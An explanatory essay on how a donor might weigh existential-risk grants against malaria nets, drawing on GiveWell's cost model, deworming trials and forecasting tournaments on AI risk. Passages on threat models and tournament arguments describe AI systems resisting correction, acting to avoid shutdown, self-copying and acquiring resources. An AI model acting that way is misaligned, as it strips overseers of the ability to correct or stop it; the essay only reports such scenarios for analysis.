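# Giving to prevent existential risks when experts disagree about their causes

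## What a donor has to decide

Existential risks are dangers that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Some philanthropists fund work they hope will reduce these risks, such as research on artificial intelligence (AI), defences against engineered diseases, diplomacy over nuclear weapons and searches for asteroids. Critics point out that humanity has never suffered such a disaster, that informed people disagree about how some of them would come about, and that the same money could buy things whose effects researchers have measured.

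Suppose a donor has $10 million and three proposals to choose from. The first would buy insecticide-treated bed nets for families in places where mosquitoes carry malaria. The second would fund research on keeping AI systems under human control, including ways to test whether a system does what its makers intend and to limit the damage if it does not. The third would pay for equipment that detects new pathogens (disease-causing organisms) early, along with protective gear for people who have to keep working through an epidemic.

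The donor is invented, but the proposals resemble projects that real funders support. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose largest funding partner is the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, pays for global health programmes, AI safety research and biosecurity. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger describes a biosecurity plan that includes reusable respirators and systems that can detect a pathogen no one knew to look for.

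Choices of this kind now involve very large sums. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press story, reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, went public in late 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* relays an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that staff have pledged perhaps $23 billion more and that the company may add about $53 billion in matching gifts. The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that owns part of the company behind ChatGPT, held a stake of about $167 billion at the end of 2025 and granted about $41 million that year, according to a New York Times report on its tax filing reproduced in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest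 US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It planned to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion in 2025. Much of the new wealth is in shares whose price may fall, and many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of theirs until spring 2027. Not all of it will go to existential risks, since the OpenAI Foundation also funds disease research. Still, 1% of the Anthropic founders' pledge would be about seven times the $157 million that Coefficient Giving put into technical AI safety in 2025.

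### The terms of the comparison

An existential risk is the risk of a disaster from which humanity would never recover. An earthquake that killed a million people would be one of the worst disasters in history, but it would not count, because humanity would recover. An asteroid large enough to darken the sky for years and end farming everywhere could count.

A threat model is a step-by-step account of how a disaster would happen, including what causes it, who or what is involved, and what could stop it. In one threat model of accidental nuclear war, a satellite reports missiles that do not exist, officers believe the report, and a president with minutes to decide orders a launch. The other side fires back. Smoke from burning cities blocks the sun, and harvests fail around the world. A second, independent sensor could stop this sequence early by giving the officers a reason to doubt the satellite.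 A donor who knows the steps can ask which of them a grant would change.

A credence is a degree of belief, stated as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone who thinks a pandemic worse than COVID-19 within twenty years is as likely as rolling a six with a fair die has a credence of about 0.17 in it. People can hold a credence without counting past events, which is useful when there are none to count. This is also why two careful people can look at the same facts and reach different credences.

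The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If a project has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives and otherwise does nothing, its expected value is 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 0, or 10 lives. The project will save either 1,000 lives or none, never 10, and there is a 99% chance that it will save none.

Cost-effectiveness is the amount of good an action does per dollar. If the project above costs $100,000, it saves one life in expectation for every $10,000. A programme that was certain to save 20 lives for the same money would be twice as cost-effective.

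The donor wants to know which of the three proposals is the most cost-effective. Researchers have estimated the main effect of bed nets by comparing people who received them with similar people who did not. For the AI and pathogen proposals, the donor knows the exact cost but has to estimate the benefit largely from subjective probabilities.

### Three questions that experts can dispute

Experts may disagree about how likely a disaster is, what would cause it, or whether a particular grant would make it less likely. These are separate questions, and a donor needs an answer to each.

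The answers are fairly well established for asteroids. Astronomers can estimate how often large ones strike by studying craters and counting the objects whose paths cross the Earth's. The cause of a strike is a rock on an orbit that they can calculate. NASA tested a remedy in 2022 by flying a spacecraft into a small asteroid, and astronomers measured how much its orbit changed. A donor may well conclude that a large strike is too unlikely to deserve the $10 million, but would be relying on evidence that most experts accept.

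AI is a much harder case, and agreement about the probability of disaster helps surprisingly little. Suppose that the donor consults three advisers, Anna, Boris and Clara, who each put the probability of an existential disaster from AI this century at 5%. (The numbers are invented; surveys of real experts show a wide spread.) Anna assigns four of her five percentage points to loss of control, in which AI systems pursue aims their makers did not intend and resist correction. She assigns the remaining point to people who deliberately misuse AI, for instance to seize power. Boris assigns one point to loss of control and four to misuse. Both think that $10 million of research would remove one ten-thousandth of the danger from loss of control and none of the danger from misuse. Clara shares Anna's view of the danger but believes that AI companies would do the same research without the grant.

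To find how much the grant would reduce total risk, the donor multiplies the probability each adviser gives to a disaster from loss of control by the share of that risk the grant would remove. For Anna, this is 0.04 × 0.0001, or four in a million.

| | Anna | Boris | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence in an AI disaster this century | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Part of it due to loss of control | 4% | 1% | 4% |
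| Share of that part which the grant removes | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | none |
| Cut in the total risk | 4 in a million | 1 in a million | none |

Anna, Boris and Clara would all give the same answer to a survey that asked only for the overall probability. Yet Anna would value the grant four times as highly as Boris would, and Clara would consider it worthless. Boris takes the risk from AI seriously, but he would want the money to go to something else, such as preventing misuse.

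Real statements of concern about AI leave the same gap in a donor's knowledge. Anthropic has said that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. A donor who accepts this has learned that a company building the technology takes the danger seriously, but still doesn't know which route to disaster is most likely or what $10 million could do about it.

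Informed people still disagree about whether loss of control over AI is a credible threat, even after hearing each other's arguments. Some doubt that AI systems will have aims of their own. Others expect that they will, but think developers will notice and correct bad aims in time. These two groups doubt different steps of the argument, so evidence that persuades one may not persuade the other.

Clara's objection has some merit, and it would stand even if everyone accepted the threat model. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company does research relevant to AI safety and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) in-house because the work has commercial value as well as public benefit. If companies do such research for their own reasons, an outside grant for the same research adds less. But Tuna told Stanford this year that companies have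 strong reasons to make AI powerful and no comparable reasons to make sure that it is deployed safely, Observer reported. They could both be right about different research. A company will probably fund safety work that improves its products, so a donor would want to look for work that companies have little reason to fund. Donors have a better chance of identifying that work, by asking researchers what they cannot get funded, than of settling the broader question of whether AI threatens humanity.

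Large funders have spent money without first resolving all this. Berger writes that he was at first sceptical that work on AI risks was as important or as tractable as his colleagues believed. Rapid progress in AI has since changed his outlook, but Coefficient Giving still has no single account of how its spending would make AI turn out well. In July 2026 it nonetheless committed up to $160 million to Resolution, a new nonprofit that researches how to align AI systems with human interests. According to Observer, this was its biggest technical AI safety grant so far. The full amount would be sixteen times the invented donor's entire budget.

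The pathogen proposal depends less on a single threat model. A good respirator filters the air in the same way whether the next catastrophic disease escapes from a laboratory by accident, comes from an attacker or jumps from animals to people. This helps a donor who cannot settle the experts' dispute about causes. But the equipment still has to reach people in time, they have to wear it, and someone has to act when a detector goes off. If a catastrophic pandemic is unlikely enough, even equipment that works perfectly may do less good than nets.

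### Why the disaster itself supplies no data

People often settle disputes about probability by waiting for cases. Insurers know how often houses burn down because houses burn down every day. No existential disaster has happened, so nobody can work out the frequency from past cases. Nobody can wait for cases to accumulate either, because such a disaster could happen only once, and extinction would leave no one to learn from it.

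The absence of a disaster so far is only weak evidence that a new danger is small. Suppose one expert thinks a new technology carries a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, and another thinks the chance is 0.1%. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is 0.99¹⁰, about 0.90, if the first expert is right, and 0.999¹⁰, about 0.99, if the second is right. Ten safe years would therefore favour the lower estimate by a ratio of only about 1.1 to 1, although the estimates differ by a factor of ten. Even a century without a catastrophe would favour it by only about 2.5 to 1.

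The risk of extinction from natural dangers such as asteroids and volcanoes is easier to estimate than the risk from advanced AI or engineered pathogens, which have no long record. Humans have lived with natural dangers for about 300,000 years, and would be unlikely to have survived that long if the yearly chance of extinction were high. This evidence needs some care, because anyone who looks back will find that humanity has survived so far, however high the risk was.

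A donor can judge single steps in a threat model using data from smaller events and experiments. Ordinary outbreaks show how fast hospitals notice a new disease, false alarms show how officers treat a warning of nuclear attack, and experiments on present AI systems show whether they evade instructions. These data don't show how often the whole chain of steps would run to the end, and they are scarcest for the last steps, where a bad event becomes irreversible.

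Berger's account of his organisation's successes shows the difference. He writes that its grants to health programmes with good evidence behind them have saved over 100,000 lives. For AI safety, he describes people and organisations. In 2019 Coefficient Giving made a first grant of $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Its first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 fellows each, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. This growth is impressive, and on Anna's threat model it may have made everyone a little safer. The number of trained researchers shows what the money bought, but nobody has a measurement that would convert it into a change in the probability of disaster.

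## What is known about the effect of malaria nets

According to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Closing the malaria gap*, an insecticide-treated net costs $2 and protects two people as they sleep. At that rate, the invented donor's $10 million would protect ten million people. GiveWell is a research group that looks for the programmes that save or improve the most lives per dollar. By the method in its *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023), the same $10 million would prevent about 2,000 deaths if the nets went to Uganda.

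The two figures are compatible because delivering a net costs more than buying it, some families don't use theirs, and most people who sleep under a net would have survived without one. But the 2,000 figure depends on a chain of estimates, some much better supported than others.

### What the trials found

The mosquitoes that carry malaria bite mainly at night. A net keeps them off, and the insecticide on it kills or repels those that land. *The fabric of life* recounts that researchers in several African countries began large trials in the late 1980s and early 1990s to find out whether treated nets saved children's lives. In most of the trials, researchers assigned whole villages at random to receive nets or go without. Richer or healthier villages were no more likely than others to get nets, so the researchers could attribute a large difference in deaths to the nets.

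Results varied somewhat between individual trials. *Comprehensive review of the evidence regarding the effectiveness of community–based primary health care* lists three trials that combined nets with community education. Child deaths fell by 25% in one, 18% in another and 33% in the third, though the trials covered different age groups.

In 2018 Pryce and colleagues pooled 23 randomised trials for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. Twelve compared treated nets with no nets, and the others compared them with untreated nets. GiveWell reports that where teams handed out treated nets, deaths from all causes among children under five were 17% lower than where there were no nets. The 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for chance, is 11% to 23%. Malaria cases were 45% lower, with an interval of 36% to 52%. Each figure comes from five trials, and only one trial contributed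 to both.

*Essential interventions for child health* repeats a Cochrane estimate that nets save about 5.5 lives a year for every 1,000 children they protect, with an interval of 3.4 to 7.7.

The trials ran between 1985 and 2002, and conditions have changed since. The nets of that time needed fresh insecticide, usually every six months, and some research teams visited homes to check that families were using them properly. No trial measured results beyond two years, whereas most countries now hand out nets every three years. Mosquitoes have also become more resistant to the usual insecticides. However, the trials could also underestimate the benefit, because researchers in western Kenya found that nets protected people in neighbouring villages that had none. If a comparison village gains from nets next door, the measured difference will be smaller than the true effect.

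### From the trials to the cost of a life

To turn the trial results into a cost per life saved, GiveWell has to estimate what a new campaign would do in a particular country. The table follows its published example, Uganda, in the December 2023 version of its model. "Measured" means someone observed the quantity itself. "Extrapolated" means GiveWell applied a measurement to another place, time or product. "Judged" means its staff chose a number after weighing incomplete evidence.

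| Step | Value for Uganda | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of delivering one net | $4.25 | Extrapolated from past campaigns and expected prices |
| Share of nets that people use | 63% | Judged, starting from use in the trials |
| People sleeping under each net in use | 1.8 | Measured in household surveys, with a small judged reduction |
| Share of those people who are under five | 17% | Extrapolated from the age mix of the population |
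| Years of full protection from each net | 2 | Extrapolated from field studies, mostly of one brand |
| Yearly chance that a child without a net dies because of malaria | 0.64% | Extrapolated by a statistical model, with a large judged addition |
| Fall in that chance for a child under a net | 51% | Measured in trials, then extrapolated to present conditions |
| Reduction because other funders might have paid | 32% | Judged |

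Each net costs $4.25 and covers 0.63 × 1.8 × 0.17 young children, or about 0.19 of a child, so covering one more child costs about $22. A grant of $1 million covers roughly 45,000 children for two years, or about 89,000 years of protection. Without nets, around 570 of these children would die because of malaria. The nets prevent 51% of those deaths, or 294 by GiveWell's unrounded figures, at about $3,400 per death prevented. Allowing for other funders reduces the number of deaths prevented to about 200 and raises the cost of preventing each one to about $5,000, GiveWell's final estimate for Uganda. Across the places where GiveWell funds campaigns, that cost ranges from about $3,000 to $8,000.

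The 51% is higher than the 45% fall in malaria cases that the trials found. The 45% was the average for everyone in the villages that received nets, including people who didn't use them. About 70% did, so GiveWell divides 45% by 0.7 and gets a 64% fall for people who used nets. This assumes that people who didn't use nets gained nothing, which the Kenyan result makes doubtful.

GiveWell reduces the 64% to allow for resistant mosquitoes. Researchers catch wild mosquitoes, expose them to insecticide and count how many die. Their results suggest that ordinary nets in Uganda now give 45% less protection than nets gave in the trials. Nets with an added chemical called piperonyl butoxide, which helps the insecticide work on resistant mosquitoes, lose only 4% in areas where the chemical is effective. GiveWell expected Uganda to receive this type and put the overall loss at 11%. It takes off a further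 5% in case the trials overstated the effect, and another 5% in case today's campaigns differ from the trials in ways it has missed. It also assumes that deaths from malaria fall by the same proportion as cases. The 44% fall in severe cases gives this some support, but only two trials measured it.

Nets also wear out. GiveWell used 11 field studies of one common brand to estimate that its nets gave 98% as much protection as the nets in the trials in the first year, 77% in the second and 52% in the third. After adjusting for less durable brands and for families who throw away usable nets when new ones arrive, it estimated that a net gives the equivalent of two years of full protection over three years.

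The number of children who would die without nets is harder to establish. Many deaths in poor rural areas go unrecorded or have no reliably identified cause, so researchers estimate malaria deaths with statistical models. GiveWell starts from one of these models and adds 0.75 of a death from other causes for every malaria death, because malaria control has often reduced total deaths by more than malaria alone could explain. It calls this addition a highly uncertain best guess.

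GiveWell's staff's central estimate is that nets in Uganda do 15.5 times as much good as giving the same money to poor households as cash. The staff also estimated how much each uncertainty could change that figure, using ranges they thought had an even chance of containing the truth. Doubt about how well nets protect a child moves the figure only between 14 and 17. Doubt about how many children die of malaria moves it between 8 and 21, and doubt about other funders moves it between 10 and 20. More net trials would therefore narrow the estimate only a little, and much less than better records of why children die would.

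Clara's objection to the AI grant, that someone else would have paid for the same work, also applies to nets. GiveWell thinks there is a 20% to 60% chance, depending on the campaign, that another funder would replace its money. In 2026 it made its largest grant so far, for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* puts the total at 92 million nets, but counts only 46 million that nobody would have distributed otherwise. GiveWell expects the grant to prevent about 67,000 deaths, at about $4,100 per death prevented. A donor to nets can at least look up how much the other large funders have promised to a country and which provinces still lack money.

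### How a death compares with extra income

GiveWell also counts benefits besides preventing deaths, because children who avoid malaria may grow into healthier adults and earn more. To compare lives with money, it uses a unit equal to the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year. Preventing the death of a child under five counts as 116 units, and preventing the death of an older person counts as 73.

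The figure of 116 reflects a view about what matters, so no trial could show that it is right. People who agree on every fact about nets may choose a different figure. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) explains that the organisation gives health 25% more weight relative to income than GiveWell does. Nets would compare better with programmes that mainly raise incomes on that scale.

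The income effect is also much less certain than the effect on deaths. GiveWell bases its estimate on two studies of past campaigns to eradicate malaria, which found that people who grew up after the campaigns earned more. Those campaigns were not randomised trials, and nets reduce malaria without eradicating it, so GiveWell cuts the estimate by 70%. Even so, higher income makes up 32% of the modelled benefit in Uganda, and GiveWell says it is nervous about relying so heavily on speculative evidence. A donor who ignored income would count about a third less benefit and still rate nets at roughly ten times the benchmark.

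### Deworming, where trials did not end the dispute

GiveWell checks this income effect partly by comparing it with estimates for other child health programmes, including deworming. The evidence on deworming is disputed, even though researchers have run many trials.

Intestinal worms are common among children in poor countries, and the pills that kill them are very cheap. In 1998 the economists Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer began a trial in 75 primary schools in western Kenya. Some schools received treatment at once, and others waited for up to three years. In 2004 Miguel and Kremer reported that treatment had cut absence from school by about a quarter. They also found that attendance had risen in untreated schools nearby, perhaps because fewer children were spreading worms. About twenty years after the trial began, a follow-up found that former pupils who had received two or three extra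 years of treatment earned about 13% more per hour.

Epidemiologists who reanalysed the original data in 2015 found errors in the computer code. After they corrected the errors, attendance was still higher in the treated schools, but the evidence that it had improved in schools further away largely disappeared. They also found that the result for the treated schools depended partly on how they combined the years of data. Miguel, Kremer and colleagues replied that the main effect on attendance survived the corrections.

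Cochrane reviewers pooled the other trials and found little or no average effect of mass deworming on children's weight, blood iron or school performance. This raises a more basic doubt, because it is hard to see how pills that barely change children's health could raise adult earnings by 13%. Defenders answer that many of the pooled trials treated children who had few worms, so the average hides the benefit to children with many.

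GiveWell has discounted the income effect heavily, counting only about 13% of the measured gain in its deworming models. Because the pills cost so little, even that fraction can make deworming look worth funding. A donor who accepts this is betting on a benefit that is probably much smaller than the trial found and may not exist. This reasoning is closer to that behind the AI grant than the existence of a trial might suggest. The deworming dispute is still narrower, since both sides agree that the pills kill worms and that a second long follow-up in another place would help settle it.

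### What happens to the price when more money arrives

The $5,000 estimate applies to campaigns that GiveWell has already chosen to support. The invented donor needs to know what another $10 million would achieve, and that depends on how much others are giving.

GiveWell funds programmes above a threshold, which it sets so that it expects to be able to fund every qualifying programme it finds. In November 2025, it set the threshold at 8 times its benchmark. According to GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), it has since lowered the threshold to 6 times the benchmark and estimates that this may add around $90 million in grants during 2026. Most of the programmes it funds are well above the threshold. GiveWell's *Malaria Consortium* (2026), a page from July, still gives a range of 9 to 23 times the benchmark for net campaigns.

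Much of the new money comes from Coefficient Giving, which in July raised its planned 2026 funding for GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. In *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), Coefficient Giving explains that it expects other donors to arrive in the next few years and wants to save lives now, while doing so is still cheaper. It also thinks that advanced AI, if the world handles it safely, could make everyone so much richer that later health aid would matter less. In November, Reid (2026) announced a further sum, including $2 billion for malaria, in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*.

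The cost of saving a life rises with spending because funders take the cheapest opportunities first. GiveWell estimates that 0.88% of young children without nets would die of malaria each year in the parts of DRC it expects to cover, compared with 0.47% in Côte d'Ivoire. A net that works equally well in both places would prevent about half as many deaths in Côte d'Ivoire. Once funders have paid for nets in the worst-hit areas, they must move on to places like Côte d'Ivoire or replace nets more often where people already have them.

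Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving expects that the cost of saving one more life could rise from about $5,000 to $15,000. GiveWell's numbers make this plausible. If 15.5 times its benchmark corresponds to $5,000 per life in Uganda, a programme with the same mix of benefits at 6 times the benchmark would cost about $13,000 per life. Coefficient Giving has halved the bar for its global health grants, to what it reckons is roughly 4.5 times GiveWell's benchmark, which would correspond to about $17,000 per life.

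At $15,000 per life, the donor's $10 million would prevent about 670 deaths instead of 2,000. Nets would then be a third as cost-effective as before, even if they protected each child just as well. The average cost per life would not show this at first. GiveWell (2026) estimates that the $427 million it directed in its 2025 accounting year will save 86,000 lives, which is still about $5,000 each. That estimate is a forecast from models like the one for Uganda, since nobody can identify the children who would otherwise have died.

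### Checking the estimates, and what they leave out

People can at least discover errors in forecasts about nets. GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* describes one that staff found while looking for faults in their own work. They had underestimated how many people would get nets without a special campaign, and correcting this lowered the programme's estimated cost-effectiveness by 20% to 25%. The error was substantial for a programme that GiveWell had recommended for more than a decade, but correcting it did not show the programme to be useless.

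Before making the DRC grant, GiveWell also looked for evidence of nets' effect outside the old trials. Provinces there run their campaigns in different years, so analysts could use a 2023–24 household survey to compare children born in the year after a campaign with children born just before it. GiveWell's *Footnotes for “Our Largest Grant To Date”* reports that mortality was 16% lower among those born after. This is encouragingly close to the fall of up to about 14% that GiveWell's model implied for the same areas. But the confidence interval for the change in mortality runs from a drop of 2.8 percentage points to a rise of 0.3, so this comparison alone cannot rule out that nets had no effect. The evidence is stronger when the analysts combine all the groups born after campaigns. GiveWell has paid an independent researcher to repeat the work and plans to submit it for peer review.

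The same survey found that more than 80% of children under one slept under a net just after a campaign, around 50% after two years, and about 20% after three. In response, GiveWell will now pay for campaigns every 24 months, instead of every 30, in up to five provinces where malaria kills the most children.

Measurement also brings independent estimates closer together. In 2025 GiveWell and Coefficient Giving each assessed a sample of the other's grants. For the grants GiveWell had recommended, mostly health programmes with good evidence, Coefficient Giving's estimates were only 1.11 times as high as GiveWell's. For Coefficient Giving's own grants, many of them for policy work and scientific research, its estimates were about three times as high as GiveWell's. Because the two organisations work closely together and use similar methods, their agreement about health programmes is weaker evidence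 than agreement between unconnected evaluators would be, and their disagreement about the other grants is stronger evidence. Neither sample included grants to prevent human extinction, for which the two would have even less data to constrain their estimates.

Fewer children die where people use malaria nets, and this is about as well established as anything in philanthropy. The trials could not show longer-run effects, and GiveWell's model includes nothing later than the protected children's adult earnings. Parents who lose fewer children may decide to have fewer, so it is uncertain how much nets increase the population. It is also uncertain whether an increase would help or strain a poor country. Free nets from abroad may let a health ministry spend more on other diseases, or may relieve politicians of pressure to deal with malaria themselves. A child who survives this year may have grandchildren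 in the next century, and no trial will track their lives. Some philosophers argue that effects of this kind are large enough to make the total effect of buying nets uncertain too.

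## What experts disagree about

Astronomers agree about the danger from asteroids almost as closely as health researchers agree about bed nets, even though nobody can run a trial comparing planets that have a defence against asteroids with planets that don't. They estimate that an asteroid more than a kilometre wide, large enough to ruin harvests around the world, hits the Earth roughly every 500,000 years, a chance of about 1 in 5,000 in an average century. They have found about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids this large, and none of those will hit the Earth in the next hundred years. Only the undiscovered 5% could, which lowers the chance for this century to about 1 in 100,000.

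People who accept this arithmetic may still disagree about whether another telescope is worth the money. With other dangers, experts disagree about more basic questions than whether a precaution is worth its cost.

### Nuclear winter, engineered diseases and AI

Experts broadly agree on how a nuclear winter would happen: smoke from burning cities would rise into the stratosphere, where there is no rain to wash it out, and dim the sun for years. They disagree about how much smoke would get that high. Climate modellers at Rutgers University and elsewhere have estimated that more than five billion people could starve after a full-scale war between the United States and Russia. A group at Los Alamos National Laboratory modelled the fires after a smaller war between India and Pakistan, and found that most of the soot would stay low enough for rain to remove it. The amount of smoke reaching the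 stratosphere depends largely on how much there is to burn in a modern city and how fiercely it would burn. Experts also disagree about how likely a nuclear war is, since they have only eight decades without one to judge from. It is also uncertain whether a grant would help, though funding ways to grow food with little sunlight could be useful even if diplomacy failed.

An engineered pandemic would begin with someone making a pathogen that spreads easily and kills most of the people it infects, then releasing it deliberately or by accident. Experts disagree about whether anyone with the skill to do this would also want to, and whether any disease could reach everyone. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to attack people with anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s, but neither hurt anyone. Sceptics take this as a sign that biological weapons are hard to make. Others reply that the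 cult shows some people will try, and that the tools have improved since. Experts disagree less about remedies such as respirators.

Experts disagree about the probability of an AI disaster, the steps that would lead to it, and the value of the work donors could fund. Researchers have done more to find out why experts disagree about AI than about any other existential risk.

### The tournament of 2022

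The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make predictions, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It wanted to find out whether experts and skilled forecasters would come to agree if they had time to argue and a reason to persuade each other. According to a summary Hadshar co-wrote with FRI, the participants were 89 experts on various dangers and 80 superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-run forecasts.

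The participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally looked at another team's arguments. FRI offered prizes for written arguments that helped others to forecast well. It could not reward accuracy about the year 2100 in the usual way, because participants would not wait that long for a prize and could not collect one after extinction. Instead it asked them to predict one another's forecasts and rewarded those who came closest. This method favours people who know their colleagues' opinions. Superforecasters did better at it than experts, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom may have discussed such questions with each other for years.

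FRI defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. The table gives the superforecasters' median estimates, so half of them gave a higher figure and half a lower one.

| Danger | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
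| Natural dangers such as asteroids and volcanoes | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| All causes | 9% | 1% |

Experts were more worried. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe from AI and a 3% chance of extinction. For all causes together, the experts' medians were 20% for catastrophe and 6% for extinction.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. This is true in percentage points, but the ratios are similar. A reader's comment on the announcement gives the nuclear experts' median for extinction as 0.55%, more than seven times the superforecasters' figure, and for AI the experts' figure is about eight times as high. The ratio is what matters to a donor, for the same reason that Anna valued the AI grant four times as highly as Boris did.

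The widest gap, by ratio, may be over engineered pathogens. The philosopher Toby Ord has put the chance that they cause an existential catastrophe at 3.3%, which is 330 times the superforecasters' estimate for extinction. His figure for AI, 10%, is only about 26 times theirs. Ord's estimates run to 2120 and include disasters that ruin humanity's prospects without killing everyone. This broader scope can explain only part of the difference, since the superforecasters gave only a 0.8% chance to an engineered disease that kills a tenth of humanity.

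Dividing each group's median estimate for extinction by its median for catastrophe gives a rough idea of how often they expected a catastrophe to end in extinction. The results suggest about one in six AI catastrophes for superforecasters and one in four for AI experts. For nuclear catastrophes, the superforecasters' figure was about one in fifty. So the two groups disagreed mostly about whether an AI catastrophe would happen, and less about how bad it would become.

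Different expectations about the pace of AI explain only a little of this disagreement. After the tournament, FRI asked participants to suppose that by 2070 cheap AI systems could fully replace human labour, or had changed the world as profoundly. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times as high, although only 23 of them answered this question.

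The teams' written arguments dealt with particular steps of the threat model. Sceptics wrote that millions of people live in very remote places, and that an AI system would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them. They expected people to defend themselves, and to refuse AI systems control of critical infrastructure because it would be too risky. Others expected people to hand over that control because it would be so efficient. They thought an AI system might act against humans to prevent them from shutting it down, or might use up resources that humans need. They also listed ways it could kill people, including engineered diseases and attacks on supply chains.

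Few participants changed their minds over four months. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and that this was easier on distant questions because nobody would soon prove them wrong. In support, they found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried others were about long-run risks from AI.

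The tournament's format may partly explain the disagreement. In *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament who was more worried about AI than most. McCluskey thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions, and he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Those who stayed were not a random sample of experts either, since 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which encourages people to do as much good as they can and has long been concerned with existential risks.

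Alexander also points out that both groups handled questions with good past data sensibly. They gave similar forecasts of global warming and of how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency. They even agreed fairly closely about how AI systems would score on several standard tests by 2030. A general inability to use evidence therefore probably doesn't explain the dispute. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, which suggests their views about AI partly reflect how fragile they think the world is.

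The exact figures are less reliable than the differences between them. In a separate survey of the public, people asked for the chance of extinction as odds, such as 1 in 1,000, gave estimates about a million times lower than people asked for a percentage. An FRI employee thought the effect was probably smaller among the tournament's participants, who were more used to the subject or to probabilities. But unless it was very much smaller, the second decimal place of 0.38% isn't reliable.

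FRI also asked the participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among different existential risks. Both groups gave the largest share to AI, even though the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as an AI one. When FRI asked how they would divide $50 billion if nobody were yet spending anything on these risks, the superforecasters put nuclear war first in the final survey. Hadshar attributes the difference to their belief that AI was underfunded at the time. These answers are closer than the probabilities to what the invented donor needs, and the groups agreed about them more. But the survey covered only how to divide money among existential risks, so it doesn't show whether the money would be better spent on any of them than on bed nets.

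### The search for questions that would change minds

In 2023 FRI tried again with fewer people, and only on AI. This project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were sceptical of existential risk from AI and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The concerned participants were all experts, suggested by effective altruists and by staff at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which paid for the project. The organisers chose people for how strongly they disagreed, so neither group was meant to represent experts in general.

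The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking, online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Persuasion explained little of this small change. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the problem.

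The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds about the risk. They concentrated on questions that events would settle by 2030, so that people could check the answers long before any disaster. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For a typical pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, the answer would on average narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of only about 5%.

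Karger gave some of the figures behind this in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The sceptics thought there was only about a 1% chance of such a finding. If it happened, their estimate of existential risk would rise tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, but would still be far below the concerned group's. If 2030 arrived without the finding, the concerned group would worry somewhat less, because years of progress would have passed without these abilities appearing.

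Most of the other cruxes mattered mainly to one group. The concerned participants would learn most from progress in research on aligning AI systems with human aims. The sceptics wanted to see whether anyone developed new lethal technologies, and whether AI systems sought power in harmful ways in practice. They were unwilling to put much weight on theoretical arguments with many steps. Many topics common in public debate, including the near-term economic effects of AI, were poor cruxes for both groups. Good economic forecasts would therefore probably not settle the dispute about existential risk.

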